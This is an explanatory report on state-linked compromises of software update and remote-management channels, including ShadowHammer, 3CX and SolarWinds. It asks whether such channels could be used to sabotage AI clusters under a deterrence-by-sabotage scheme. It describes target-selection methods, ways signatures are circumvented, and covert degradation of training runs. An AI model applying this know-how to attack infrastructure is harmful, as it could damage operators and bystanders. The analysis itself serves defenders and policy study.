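# State compromises of software update and remote-management channels, and what they show about attacks on AI clusters

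## How vendors keep access to machines they have sold

A supply-chain compromise is an attack on a supplier to reach its customers. When the supplier sells software, the attacker usually takes over a route the supplier already has into its customers' machines. One such route is the update channel, through which a vendor delivers new code to installed products. Another is remote-management software, which lets an administrator or contractor run commands on many machines from a distance. Makers of servers and chips also have a route through firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips, because they keep supplying new versions after the sale.

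The best-documented attacks of this kind came through tax software popular in Ukraine (NotPetya, 2017), the network-monitoring product SolarWinds Orion (2020), an update tool from the computer maker ASUS (ShadowHammer), 3CX's telephone software and Kaseya's remote-management software. Criminals carried out the Kaseya attack, while governments or security firms have linked the other four, with varying confidence, to state-backed groups.

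These cases matter for AI because some strategists expect states to restrain one another's AI programmes by threatening to sabotage them. The natural target is the AI cluster, thousands of accelerator chips joined by a fast network and run as one machine to train or serve AI models. A cluster depends on drivers, firmware and management software that its owner did not write, so a state that took over a vendor's update or remote-management channel would seem to have a way in.

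### From source code to the customer's machine

An update starts as source code, the text that programmers write and keep in a version control system, which records every change. A set of machines called the build system compiles this code into a file that a computer can run. The vendor then signs the file and puts it on a distribution server. Software on the customer's machine downloads the file, checks the signature and installs the update, often with nobody watching.

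Code signing adds a cryptographic signature to a file, which shows that the file was signed with the vendor's private key and has not been altered since. The vendor's signing system computes a short fingerprint of the finished file and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The customer's machine already holds the matching public key, or the public key of an authority that vouches for it. The machine computes the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if even one byte has changed since signing.

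An attacker can corrupt an update in the build, on the server or in transit. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, gives a known example for each stage. The build example is SolarWinds, where attackers placed an implant, hidden code for later use, on the build platform, and it added malicious behaviour during each build. The server example is Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers downloaded directly.

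An attacker can corrupt an update in transit without access to the vendor. *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks*, published by the security firm ESET in November 2025, describes a group that ESET calls China-aligned. The group takes over a router or similar device near the victim and diverts update requests to its own server, which supplies a malicious file instead of the real update. ESET has traced victims of these hijacked updates since 2019 in the United States, Taiwan, China, Hong Kong, New Zealand and Cambodia.

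In 2025, attackers hijacked updates to Notepad++, a free text editor. They broke into the company that hosted the editor's website and sent selected users to false update instructions, without changing the program's code. According to Security Affairs' *Nation-state hack exploited hosting infrastructure to hijack Notepad++ updates*, they had access to the hosting server until 2 September and then continued the attack with stolen credentials. Several researchers judged the group likely to be Chinese and state-sponsored, mainly because it chose its victims so narrowly.

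An attacker who controls the channel can also block an update so that customers stay exposed to a flaw their vendor has already fixed. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes this case.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing is a good defence against tampering on the server or in transit, provided that the customer's machine checks the signature. The Notepad++ attackers relied on this check being missing. TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers* quotes the notice to users, which attributed their success to "insufficient update verification controls" in older versions.

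Corruption in the build, by contrast, comes before the signature. The signing system computes its fingerprint from whatever file the build system hands over, so if that file contains the attacker's code, the signature covers that code too. Every customer's machine then correctly finds that the file hasn't changed since the vendor signed it. The security vendor Evertrust explains that this is why the tampered SolarWinds file carried a valid signature. The implant swapped one source file during compilation and put the original back afterwards, so the vendor's source code records showed no change.

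A signature therefore establishes less than people commonly assume. ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, a US intelligence guidance document, describes it as an indicator that the developer has approved the software, but nobody at SolarWinds had approved the malicious code in any ordinary sense. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a joint paper by the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, more carefully describes a signature as identifying who controlled the code at the time of signing, and an intruder in the build system shares that control.

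Cooper and colleagues list other ways to get around the check. An attacker may steal the private key and use it to sign any file, or trick an authority that vets applicants badly into issuing a certificate. Theft does more harm in systems that have only limited means of revoking a stolen key. Their remedies include keeping keys in dedicated hardware, requiring two people to approve each signing, and reviewing code beforehand. Reviewing the source code would not have caught the SolarWinds change, because the source was clean. SLSA proposes provenance, a record from the build platform of which sources went into a file and how it was built, which customers can compare with what they expected. According to SLSA, stronger protection of the build platform makes this record harder to forge, but an attacker with enough control of the platform might still forge one.

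### Four levels of privilege

How much harm a corrupted update can do depends on the privilege of the software it updates, which is how much of the machine that software can read or change. The operating system shares out the processor, memory and devices among all the other programs, and its core, the kernel, can reach all of them.

A remote-management tool runs on top of the operating system with an administrator's rights, and it stops when the operating system stops. CISA notes that IT-management, antivirus and remote-access products need elevated privileges to work well. It adds that they often request more than they need during installation, and that customers often accept the default. These products also tend to be installed on every machine in a network, including the servers that control user accounts.

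A driver is the software through which the operating system controls a piece of hardware, such as an accelerator chip. Drivers run close to the kernel, as Cooper and colleagues put it, so a malicious one can reach far more of the machine than an ordinary program can. The operating system loads its drivers when it starts, and they do not run while it is off. The maker of the operating system often reviews and signs other companies' drivers and can later revoke a signature, which is an extra obstacle for an attacker.

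Firmware works before or beneath the operating system. The boot firmware, known as BIOS or UEFI, runs when the machine powers on and starts the operating system. Other firmware runs inside individual devices for as long as they have power. Both can therefore run when the operating system has crashed or has not yet loaded. Firmware also gets fewer outside checks, because a single organisation typically writes it, authorises and signs it, and builds the component that verifies the signature. An intruder deep inside that organisation may not face a check by anyone outside it.

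A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server board that can power, monitor and reinstall the server remotely. Administrators use BMCs to manage large numbers of servers at once. A BMC allows remote control "even when the system is shut down" (CISA, 2023), as long as the machine is plugged in (SecurityWeek). Its firmware runs outside the operating system's control and has access to all the server's resources, according to the official guidance quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. NSA (2023) warned that intruders could use a BMC to switch off security features, alter data on attached disks or spread implants and disruptive instructions through a network.

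Deeper access does not always make a corrupted update easier to deliver. CISA observed in 2023 that operators often overlook the controllers' firmware updates. Outdated firmware leaves old flaws open to intruders, but an intruder who has corrupted the vendor's latest release must wait for somebody to install it.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

The best-known account of sabotage between AI powers is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that a state is in danger when a rival is close to building it. The rival might lose control of the system, which would put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and might gain a lasting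 monopoly on power. The paper therefore predicts that states will disable a threatening project before it is complete, and that each state, expecting this, will hold back. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks and colleagues list the means in order of escalation, starting with espionage. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Then come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes, and wider hostilities. They think strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary and urge states to improve their cyberattack options to avoid them. They argue for covert methods partly because training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage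 harder to detect. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, the malicious code that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

They deny advocating attacks on other countries' facilities and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. The denial is fair, but they do advise states to prepare the means for such attacks.

The scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends heavily on whether cyberattacks would work, and the paper treats sabotaging an AI project as relatively easy. In the critical literature on the scheme, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

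In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues write mostly about the effects a saboteur might want. They mention insiders and unknown flaws in office software as ways in, but do not discuss vendors' update channels. Elsewhere, they propose using such a channel to stop the smuggling of AI chips. Firmware updates would let a chip detect that it had crossed an unauthorised border and disable its key functions. If a vendor can disable a smuggled chip this way, a state that had captured the vendor's channel might be able to disable a rival's cluster.

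### What the channel would have to deliver

That step holds only if five premises are true. The attacker's code must get to the machines that matter (reach). It must stay unnoticed until the attacker uses it (concealment). The damage must be limited to the target (containment). The victim must be unable to remove the code quickly (persistence). And the access must be meant for damage, or its holder must at least be able to use it for damage (intent).

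Reach covers both the number and the kind of machines that receive the code. By default, a corrupted update goes to all of a vendor's customers who install it, and even a very large group of customers may not include the one cluster the attacker cares about. The wide distribution that makes reach likely also makes containment harder, because collateral damage, meaning harm to machines or organisations other than the intended target, grows with every unintended recipient. CISA gives the example of NotPetya, which spread well beyond Ukraine. Attackers can partly limit this damage by sending further malicious code, called the second stage, only to chosen victims. CISA describes this pattern of indiscriminate first entry and selective second step as common.

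ITPro's *Software supply chain attacks are rife* quotes NIST's explanation that such attacks are stealthy because they travel through legitimate channels that customers trust implicitly. Dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and its discovery, measures their success. A state holding sabotage in reserve needs a long dwell time, because it cannot know in advance when a rival's project will look dangerous enough to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to disable the other's projects to be common knowledge, but a state that revealed which vendor it had penetrated would lose the access. It could announce only a general capability, which would deter its rival only if the rival believed it.

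Whether a compromise survives cleanup depends largely on the level of the system the attacker has reached. Reinstalling the operating system would ordinarily remove a malicious driver or management tool, but it may leave firmware untouched. Persistence matters for deterrence because a state that can restore its cluster within days has lost little.

An attacker's intent is the hardest premise to test from outside. CISA says that attackers who gain entry may steal data, conduct surveillance, disable systems or even cause physical harm, and the first step toward any of these is often to install more malware tailored to a chosen victim. A defender who finds that malware early may know a good deal about what it can do but very little about what its owner wanted it for.

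## Reach and target selection: ASUS ShadowHammer

A supply-chain compromise can reach far more machines than the attacker wants to get into, though accounts of these attacks often confuse the two numbers. Published estimates of the reach of the ShadowHammer attack on ASUS range from half a million machines to a million or more, while the target lists that researchers have recovered cover only a few hundred. An attacker that controls a widely used channel can therefore use it against only a few machines, provided it can tell them from the rest.

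### How the tampered updates worked

The Taiwanese company ASUS was the world's fifth-largest PC vendor in 2017. Most of its computers come with Live Update, a program that fetches new applications, drivers and boot firmware from ASUS's servers. From June to November 2018, attackers used those servers to distribute a tampered version of Live Update, according to *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), the first post on the attack by Kaspersky, the Russian security firm that discovered it. The tampered file was an ordinary Windows program. Live Update could also deliver firmware, but Kaspersky did not report any tampered firmware.

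The attackers seem not to have used ASUS's build system. Kaspersky reported in April 2019 that they took a copy of Live Update that ASUS had compiled in 2015, overwrote part of it with their own code, and signed the result with a genuine ASUS certificate. ASUS's legitimate updates carried a different certificate, issued under stricter rules that require special hardware. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had either copied the weaker certificates or used a machine on ASUS's network where they were installed. ASUS had signed at least 3,000 legitimate files with the same certificates, which made them hard to revoke. A month after Kaspersky's warning, the company was still signing new software with one of them.

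Once installed, the code looked for particular machines by their MAC addresses, the normally unique numbers that identify network adapters. It computed a hash of each adapter's address and compared the hashes with a list stored in the code. If it found a match, it requested a second stage from a server whose web address imitated an ASUS site. On any other machine it went no further, except that versions from July 2018 onwards wrote a small settings file, as F-Secure's *A Hammer Lurking In The Shadows* (2019) describes.

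Kaspersky found the tampered program on 29 January 2019 and met ASUS two days later. By then the attack had stopped and the server no longer supplied the second stage, so researchers could not establish what that stage did. Kaspersky says the attack went undetected for so long partly because the signatures were valid and partly because the code stayed silent on machines outside the list. Some users had noticed something odd. In June 2018 one user posted a picture of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number, and another sent a file to a public malware-scanning service. Kaspersky thinks the second user uploaded the genuine updater instead of the file the updater had fetched.

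### Who was behind it, and whom they wanted

Kaspersky linked ShadowHammer to a known group, Barium, but its first post says that precise attribution was not available. The post says that evidence connected ShadowHammer to ShadowPad, a 2017 attack that hid a backdoor in server-management software from the company NetSarang. Microsoft had identified the group behind ShadowPad as Barium in court documents, and Dark Reading (2019) describes Barium as Chinese.

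Much of the published evidence about who carried out the attack consists of code similarities. One encryption routine also appears in PlugX, a backdoor popular with Chinese-speaking groups, but Kaspersky says this does not indicate a strong connection to PlugX's creators. Symantec's *ASUS Software Updates Used for Supply Chain Attacks*, which confirmed the attack from the security firm's own data, called the attackers unknown and their motive unclear. ASUS (2019) blamed the kind of group that usually works for "a couple of specific countries" but named none. BeyondMachines, a security site, has since called the attackers Chinese state-sponsored hackers, which goes further than Kaspersky did.

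Much less is known about the targets, and Kaspersky could not say who the ultimate victims were. Adapter makers receive blocks of MAC addresses, so an address shows who made the adapter but not who owns the computer. Most of the listed adapters came from ASUS, followed by Intel, AzureWave, Liteon and Hon Hai, according to bit-tech's *Kaspersky unlocks more ShadowHammer details*. F-Secure concluded from the many wireless adapters on the list that the targets were mostly laptops. At least one target used VMware's virtual machine software, which Kaspersky says is common among software engineers.

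### Six hundred addresses, 57,000 machines and a million

Among their own customers, Kaspersky found more than 57,000 users who had installed the tampered program, and Symantec found at least 13,000. All the larger figures are estimates. Kaspersky said it could not calculate a total from its own data but thought the attack had possibly affected over a million users, a figure The Register (2019) describes as an extrapolation from the 57,000. Symantec estimated up to half a million, and *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, also gave about 500,000.

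The two firms' estimates probably differ because each firm extrapolated from its own customers, who are not a representative sample of ASUS owners. Kaspersky warned that the distribution of its users strongly influenced its figures by country. Neither post explains how the firm reached its total, so there is little basis for preferring either estimate.

The list of 600 addresses covered targets worldwide, so it should be compared with the worldwide number of machines that received the code. That gives roughly 1 target in 830 machines if half a million received it and 1 in 1,700 if a million did. Dividing by the 57,000 machines that belonged to Kaspersky customers gives about 1 in 95, which is misleading because many of the targets may not have been Kaspersky customers. If the targets used Kaspersky's products as often as other ASUS owners did, only about 35 to 70 of the listed addresses would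 have belonged to its customers.

The figure of 600 is a minimum because it comes only from the samples that researchers found. Kaspersky collected 230 samples containing 14 different lists of 8 to 307 addresses, and noted that other samples might contain other addresses. Published totals differ slightly for the same reason. Kaspersky's tool for checking whether a computer was on the list contained 619 addresses, and CERT-EU gave about 660.

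The attackers often identified a machine by two addresses, so 600 addresses may represent fewer than 600 computers. F-Secure found that the longest list held 433 addresses for 307 devices, and at that rate 600 addresses would represent about 425 devices. But some addresses belong to many machines. Every user of one version of VMware has the same address for a virtual adapter, and all users of a certain Huawei USB modem apparently share an address too. In an article for general readers, Kaspersky therefore concluded that the list did not limit the targets to 600. Kaspersky qualified this in its technical report, explaining that the attackers paired such shared addresses with a second one from the machine's real network card.

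Even an accurate count of the listed machines would not give the number of victims. The Hacker News (2019) reported that the attackers had pushed the second stage to nearly 600 users, but the list shows only which machines they targeted. A listed machine received the second stage only if its owner had installed the tampered update while the server was running, and nobody has published a count of the machines that received it. ASUS, on the other hand, understated the infections. It said that the attackers had implanted malicious code in "a small number of devices" while trying to reach a very small group of users. The target list is consistent with the second claim, but the first is hard to reconcile with 57,000 installations among one security firm's customers.

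### Choosing victims without a list

In 2017 more than two million customers received a tampered version of CCleaner, a popular Windows clean-up program. The first-stage code sent details of each machine to the attackers' server, which selected the machines that would get the second stage. Dark Reading names Cisco, Microsoft, Google, Sony and HTC among the companies whose data the attackers wanted. The SolarWinds attackers also selected victims on their own server, and the code in M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian tax program that spread NotPetya, collected company registration codes that would have allowed a similar choice.

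Selecting targets at the server requires less advance knowledge than ShadowHammer's method. The attacker can wait to see who has installed the update, pick targets by company name, and change them later without issuing a new version. But every infected machine has to contact the attacker, which gives defenders a chance to notice the traffic on two million computers instead of a few hundred.

A list inside the code avoids that traffic, but anyone who finds the code also finds the list. ShadowHammer's attackers stored only hashes of the addresses, but researchers at the Australian firm Skylight recovered 583 addresses in less than an hour on a rented machine and published them, The Hacker News reported. A state that used this method against a rival's data centre would leave evidence of which machines it was targeting.

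Other attackers have selected targets by the software on the machine. In 2025 and 2026, attackers distributed a tampered installer for QuickFox, a Chinese program that speeds up access to Chinese websites. Their code stopped if it found the computer game store Steam and continued if it found programming tools or cryptocurrency wallets, according to TechRadar's *Hackers caught hijacking this Chinese Windows VPN's installers to spread malware*. Tampered video games that Kaspersky examined alongside ShadowHammer used a cruder filter, stopping on any machine set to Russian or Simplified Chinese.

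An attacker can also avoid the problem by picking a vendor whose customers are all of interest. ESET tied one such case to ScarCruft, which it describes as aligned with North Korea. The group tampered with software from a gaming site for ethnic Koreans in China, a community that includes many refugees and defectors (Help Net Security, *North Korean hackers trojanize gaming platform to spy on ethnic Koreans*, 2026). The attackers had chosen a small channel that reached mostly people they wanted to watch.

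### Choosing by position on the network

An attacker who controls part of the network between a vendor and its customers can choose victims by where they connect. Flame, a spying tool that researchers discovered in 2012 and tied to the makers of Stuxnet, worked this way. Its operators had tricked a Microsoft system into issuing a certificate that let them sign files as if they came from Microsoft. They redirected the update program on chosen machines to their own server, and those machines accepted its files because of the forged signature. Everyone else kept receiving genuine updates from Microsoft's servers, which the operators had not broken into.

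Many programs check their updates less carefully than Windows does, so later attackers have often needed no forged signature. In the router hijacks by PlushDaemon, ESET found that the group's server checked which web address a machine requested, such as one belonging to Sogou Input Method, a Chinese keyboard program. Sogou had over 450 million monthly users in 2023, according to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, so anyone able to intercept its updates could reach a very large number of users.

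A different group, which ESET calls SlippyNunchucks, did so in 2026, according to a summary of ESET's November findings in Infosecurity Magazine (2026). ESET assessed with high confidence that the group is associated with state surveillance aligned with China's interests. Sogou fetched a settings file for brand promotions over an unencrypted connection. From July the group tampered with DNS look-ups so that some users' requests went to servers it controlled. The false settings made Sogou download an implant and place it where the program's own components would run it.

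The victims were in several countries, and ESET gave no total. They included a multinational gambling company, an internet café in Dubai and a university student in Denmark. The gambling company fits ESET's theory that the group supports Chinese law enforcement. The café and the student are harder to explain, and may have been deliberate targets or just users of an affected network. In late October, Tencent, which owns Sogou, moved the requests to an encrypted connection and made the program check the server's identity.

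Selective delivery of this kind is hard to trace from the victim's side. When another China-linked group, Evasive Panda, delivered malware through updates to Tencent's QQ messaging program, ESET thought the attackers might have broken into Tencent's update servers and added a filter that sent malware to chosen users and genuine updates to the rest. It also considered that they might have intercepted the traffic on its way. Volexity, a US security firm, later confirmed interception in a related case, where the attackers controlled an internet provider's domain look-up system. In the Sogou case, ESET could not tell whether the tampering took place in customers' routers or at a provider.

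### Finding one data centre among a vendor's customers

ShadowHammer's reach is weak evidence about attacks on AI clusters. ASUS supplied Live Update with notebook computers, and consumers accounted for 80 per cent of the infected machines that Symantec saw. To attack a cluster this way, a state would have to compromise a vendor whose products run there. Many of that vendor's other customers might also be data centres, some perhaps in the attacker's own country or an allied one. Selecting the right targets would then matter even more than it did in the ASUS attack, because an error could disable a friendly cluster.

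Targeting by a list of identifiers is the most exact method, but the attacker must know the identifiers in advance. Nobody outside the group knows how ShadowHammer's attackers obtained theirs. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, told Dark Reading that the identifiers may have come from earlier supply-chain compromises such as ShadowPad and CCleaner. He also thought the group might have entered ASUS through the CCleaner attack, which had ASUS on its target list. F-Secure suggested that the attackers might have collected some of the MAC addresses by listening to wireless networks.

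Listening to wireless traffic works for laptops that people carry around, but servers in a guarded building mostly communicate by cable. Raiu's explanation is more plausible for a foreign data centre, and it implies an earlier intrusion at the operator or at a supplier that keeps records of the equipment. This weakens the case for an update channel as an easy first way in, because the attacker would already have needed some access to a closely related network. The channel could still be useful as a second step if it gave deeper privileges than the earlier intrusion or reached more machines.

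The alternatives require less knowledge, but each has a weakness. Code that examines a machine's contents can identify the kind of machine but not its owner. Selecting targets at the attacker's server works only if the infected machine can send messages out, and a careful operator can block or at least record those messages. Interception requires a suitable position on the network, and it fails against a customer that checks signatures properly unless the attacker can forge them, as Flame's operators did.

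A target list can also match the wrong machines. Didier Stevens (2019), a security analyst, reports in *list-interfaces.xlsm* that one of his laptops matched the published ShadowHammer addresses, although nobody had targeted him. The laptop ran VMware and had an address shared with other machines. The attackers' code would have checked a second address before acting, but an attacker who didn't notice that an identifier was shared would attack unintended machines.

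Omissions are harder for the attacker to notice, because the code stays inactive on a target missing from the list, just as it does on a machine that was never a target. ShadowHammer's attackers could revise their list as they went. F-Secure dated twelve versions between 12 June and 19 October 2018, in which the number of targeted devices rose from 18 to 307 and then fell back to 18. A spy who misses a laptop loses some information but can add the laptop to the next version. A state holding sabotage in reserve has less room for error. The operator may replace servers or network cards at any time, and unless the attacker has another source of information about the hardware, it may learn that its list is out of date only when it tries to stop a training run and fails.

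## Reach through a supplier's supplier: 3CX

ShadowHammer's attackers broke into the company whose customers they wanted to reach. An attacker can also start further back, by breaking into a company whose software someone at the supplier uses. The attacker's code can then reach a target through one of its own vendors, even if the target buys nothing from the first company.

Attackers compromised 3CX, which makes software for voice and video calls, through an earlier software supply-chain attack before its customers began installing a tampered app in March 2023. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the security firm 3CX hired to investigate, said his firm had never before found concrete evidence of one such attack leading to another, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*.

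### From a trading program to 3CX's build systems

The 3CX attack began at Trading Technologies, which makes software for trading futures. The company retired its X_TRADER program in April 2020 but still offered it on its website in 2022. By November 2021 attackers had added a backdoor to the installer and signed it with the company's own certificate. It is still unclear how they built and signed a discontinued product without anyone noticing.

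In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* describes what happened next. The backdoor gave the attackers administrator control of the computer, and Mandiant believes they used it to steal the employee's work credentials. Two days after the infection they used those credentials to enter 3CX's network through its VPN, the encrypted connection for remote staff. They gathered more credentials, moved from machine to machine and took over the systems that built the Windows and Mac versions of 3CX's desktop calling app. 3CX then signed the tampered app and sent it to customers.

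The whole chain ran as follows:

> Trading Technologies' website → a 3CX employee's own computer → 3CX's network → 3CX's build systems → customers who installed the desktop app → a few machines that the attackers chose for a fuller implant

Trading Technologies disputes that this was a supply-chain attack. It told Zero Day that it had never supplied 3CX, that nobody could use X_TRADER without an account, and that it knew of no reason for a 3CX employee to download it. The company is right that there was no commercial link, but this makes the route harder to defend against, because a customer who asked 3CX for a complete list of its suppliers would not have found Trading Technologies on it.

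### What the customers received

3CX claimed more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. Only the desktop app carried the attackers' code, and the number of infected machines is unknown. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, said that hundreds of thousands had probably downloaded the app. Three weeks later Mandiant still had no figure for infected machines.

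The security firm Huntress (2023) came closest to measuring how widely the tampered app was installed. It sent 2,783 incident reports about the app to the organisations it protects, which had about 8,000 machines running 3CX software. If each report concerned one machine, about 35 per cent of those machines had the tampered version. That rate can't be applied to all 12 million 3CX users, because some of them may never have installed the desktop app.

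The app kept working normally, and the malicious code did nothing for at least seven days. The Windows version then fetched a list of the attackers' servers from GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and downloaded a program that collected details of the machine and its browser history. This account comes from *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), a joint advisory by South Korea's intelligence service (NIS) and Britain's cyber security agency (NCSC).

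Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* (Securelist, 2023) reported that fewer than ten machines also had a backdoor called Gopuram, which let the attackers work with files, start programs and load further modules. Kaspersky believed it was the final payload and that the attackers had placed it with "surgical precision". The count includes only machines Kaspersky could see, so the true number may be higher.

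Eight months later, NIS and NCSC said that the browser-history stealer was the only further stage anyone had observed on Windows, and did not mention Gopuram. Kaspersky's account is more convincing because it describes the files on the infected machines and how they worked. It also fits what was seen by CrowdStrike (2023), the security firm that disclosed the attack, which reported attackers operating machines by hand "in a small number of cases". Mandiant found a different implant inside 3CX's own network, according to 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response* (2023). It was stored in the same Windows folder as Gopuram, and its file name followed the same pattern.

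### A week of alarms

On 22 March 2023 the security firm SentinelOne saw a jump in alerts about the 3CX app, and its product began blocking the app automatically. The Windows files that Huntress examined carried a 3CX signature dated 13 March. Their malicious code waited at least seven days before acting, so it could not have become active before 20 March. The alerts therefore probably started within days of its first activity.

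Customers raised the alerts on 3CX's user forum. TechTarget reported that moderators appeared to treat them as SentinelOne's mistake and told customers to contact that firm. Galea later admitted that 3CX had not taken the alert very seriously, because security products often flag calling software. The company did upload the app to VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. SentinelOne's product had reacted to the app's behaviour on customers' machines, which a scan of the file alone could easily miss.

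ReversingLabs, a software security firm, says many organisations, and some of the contractors who manage security for others, also decided that the alerts were false positives and told their security products to ignore the app. Fortinet, another security vendor, says much the same. Neither gives a number, so it is impossible to tell what share of customers switched off a correct warning. Huntress knew the app was malicious but did not automatically cut off the affected machines, because that might have taken its customers' phones out of service.

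CrowdStrike publicly reported the attack on 29 March, sixteen days after the date on the signature. NIS and NCSC credit quick detection by security software on customers' machines with limiting the damage. 3CX had scanned its code before release, and Apple had checked the Mac version for malware and approved it, but neither check stopped the attack.

### Attribution and motive

Governments and security firms attribute the attack to North Korea. On the day of disclosure, CrowdStrike suspected a group it calls Labyrinth Chollima. Two days later it matched the malicious code's encryption key and network traffic to an earlier campaign that it had attributed to that group with high confidence. Mandiant, which calls the attackers UNC4736, had high confidence in a North Korean connection. Kaspersky named the North Korean group Lazarus with medium to high confidence, partly because Gopuram had turned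 up in 2020 on the same machines as a backdoor that researchers attribute to Lazarus. The joint South Korean and British advisory later listed 3CX among attacks by North Korea-based actors.

Money seems to have been the main motive. Securelist reports that the attackers were specifically interested in cryptocurrency companies, and Mandiant described them as financially motivated. As of April 2023, Mandiant had not seen them make any money from the intrusions, so they may have been discovered before they could. Espionage may also have played a part, because MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, says that later targeting included the defence sector. None of these accounts describes an attempt to damage a customer's machines.

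### Whether an attacker can aim a chain

The attackers seem to have reached 3CX through X_TRADER by luck. Trading Technologies counted only 97 people who had downloaded the tampered installer, and the program had served banks and their clients. Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe* found four more victims, two in energy and two in financial trading, and judged that the attackers were probably after money. An attacker planning to get into a telephone-software company would be unlikely to start with a retired trading program. Mandiant could not find out why the 3CX employee downloaded it, so the attackers might have steered the employee towards it, but that is a guess.

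After that, the attackers depended much less on luck. They were inside 3CX within two days and went on to the systems that let them reach its customers. They seem to have compromised victims broadly and then chosen which to pursue. Ben Read, who led Mandiant's work on cyber espionage, told reporters that supply-chain attacks give attackers a greater pool of victims, according to CyberScoop's *3CX supply chain attack was the result of a previous supply chain*. A large pool of victims is more useful for theft than for sabotage.

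Suppose, for illustration, that a chain of compromises has four links and each has an even chance of working. The whole chain then succeeds about once in sixteen attempts. A thief who will accept any cryptocurrency firm as a victim can start twenty such chains and have roughly a 72 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A saboteur who wants one particular AI cluster gets the same odds only if all twenty chains lead to that cluster.

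A long chain also takes time. Sixteen months passed between the signing of the tampered X_TRADER and the release of the tampered 3CX app. The attackers could wait that long because cryptocurrency firms would still be there to target. A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project before it is complete can't count on an employee somewhere installing the right program in time.

Every added link also gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. In February 2022 researchers at Google found that North Korean hackers had broken into Trading Technologies' website and planted code to infect visitors. The researchers evidently did not know that the same site was offering the tampered installer. If they had found it, they might have stopped the attack a year before it reached 3CX's customers. Finding one compromise can also expose others. Investigators traced the 3CX breach back to X_TRADER,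 and Symantec reported the four other victims a day after Mandiant published its findings.

An attack on a software developer in June 2025 ended before it reached any customers. The developer noticed repeated attempts to connect to its administrators' computers from accounts that had no reason to do so. By then, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026), a group called BO Team had taken over nearly all the company's key systems, including those that built and signed its software. The group usually steals data, locks victims' systems with ransomware and boasts about it online. This time it destroyed nothing and planted backdoors for later use, and Kaspersky concluded that it was probably preparing to attack the developer's customers.

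There is better evidence from South Korea that attackers deliberately chain supply-chain compromises to reach a chosen target. NIS and NCSC describe an attack from March 2023 in which the attackers planted malicious code in an article on a media outlet's website and set it to run only for visitors from certain network addresses. On those visitors' computers, the code exploited a flaw in MagicLine4NX, a security authentication program. The attackers then exploited a second product, which passed data between the target's internet-facing machines and its internal network, and used its synchronisation function to carry their code inside. The advisory says that one supply-chain compromise led to another in an attack on a specific target.

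The internal malware then tried to contact the attackers' server, but the second product's security policy blocked it. The advisory says that large amounts of information could otherwise have leaked. Blocking outgoing traffic is a good defence against spying, but sabotage code could do its damage without sending anything out, and these attackers had already chosen their victims. Their task was easier than that of the 3CX attackers, however, because they exploited flaws in products their target already used and did not have to hope that one company's software would turn up inside another.

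Attackers could reach an AI cluster through its staff's computers in the same way. 3CX's calling app would normally run on office machines, not on a cluster's servers, so infecting those machines would be only a first step. But the attackers entered 3CX with one employee's credentials, and the credentials of an engineer who maintains a cluster could give them a way into it.

### Chains through shared code

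The attackers had access to 3CX's build system, and the Windows app contained a malicious copy of FFmpeg, a free library for handling audio and video. 3CX first blamed the breach on the outside library and said its own development environment was intact. But ReversingLabs explains that the open-source project was not compromised. Other programs that used FFmpeg were therefore unaffected.

If attackers had altered FFmpeg at its source, every developer who took the new version would have built the attackers' code into other products. Programmers rely on thousands of such packages of ready-made code, which they download from public collections, and one package often brings in others automatically. Much of the software that runs on AI clusters depends on these packages. An attacker who takes over a popular package needs less luck than the X_TRADER attackers did, because a target's build system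 may download the code without anyone deciding to install it.

But a popular package also reaches everyone else who uses it, so the attacker again has to single out one target among many users, as ShadowHammer's attackers did. Anyone can download and inspect a public package, so malicious code is harder to hide there than in a commercial vendor's finished program. An operator can also pin the versions it uses, so a tampered release would reach its machines only after somebody chose to update.

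## Remote-management tools: Kaseya and Viasat

The ASUS and 3CX attackers had to tamper with a program, get a genuine signature on it and wait for customers to install it. An attacker who takes over a remote-management tool can skip these steps, because customers have already installed the tool and it is designed to run whatever its operator sends.

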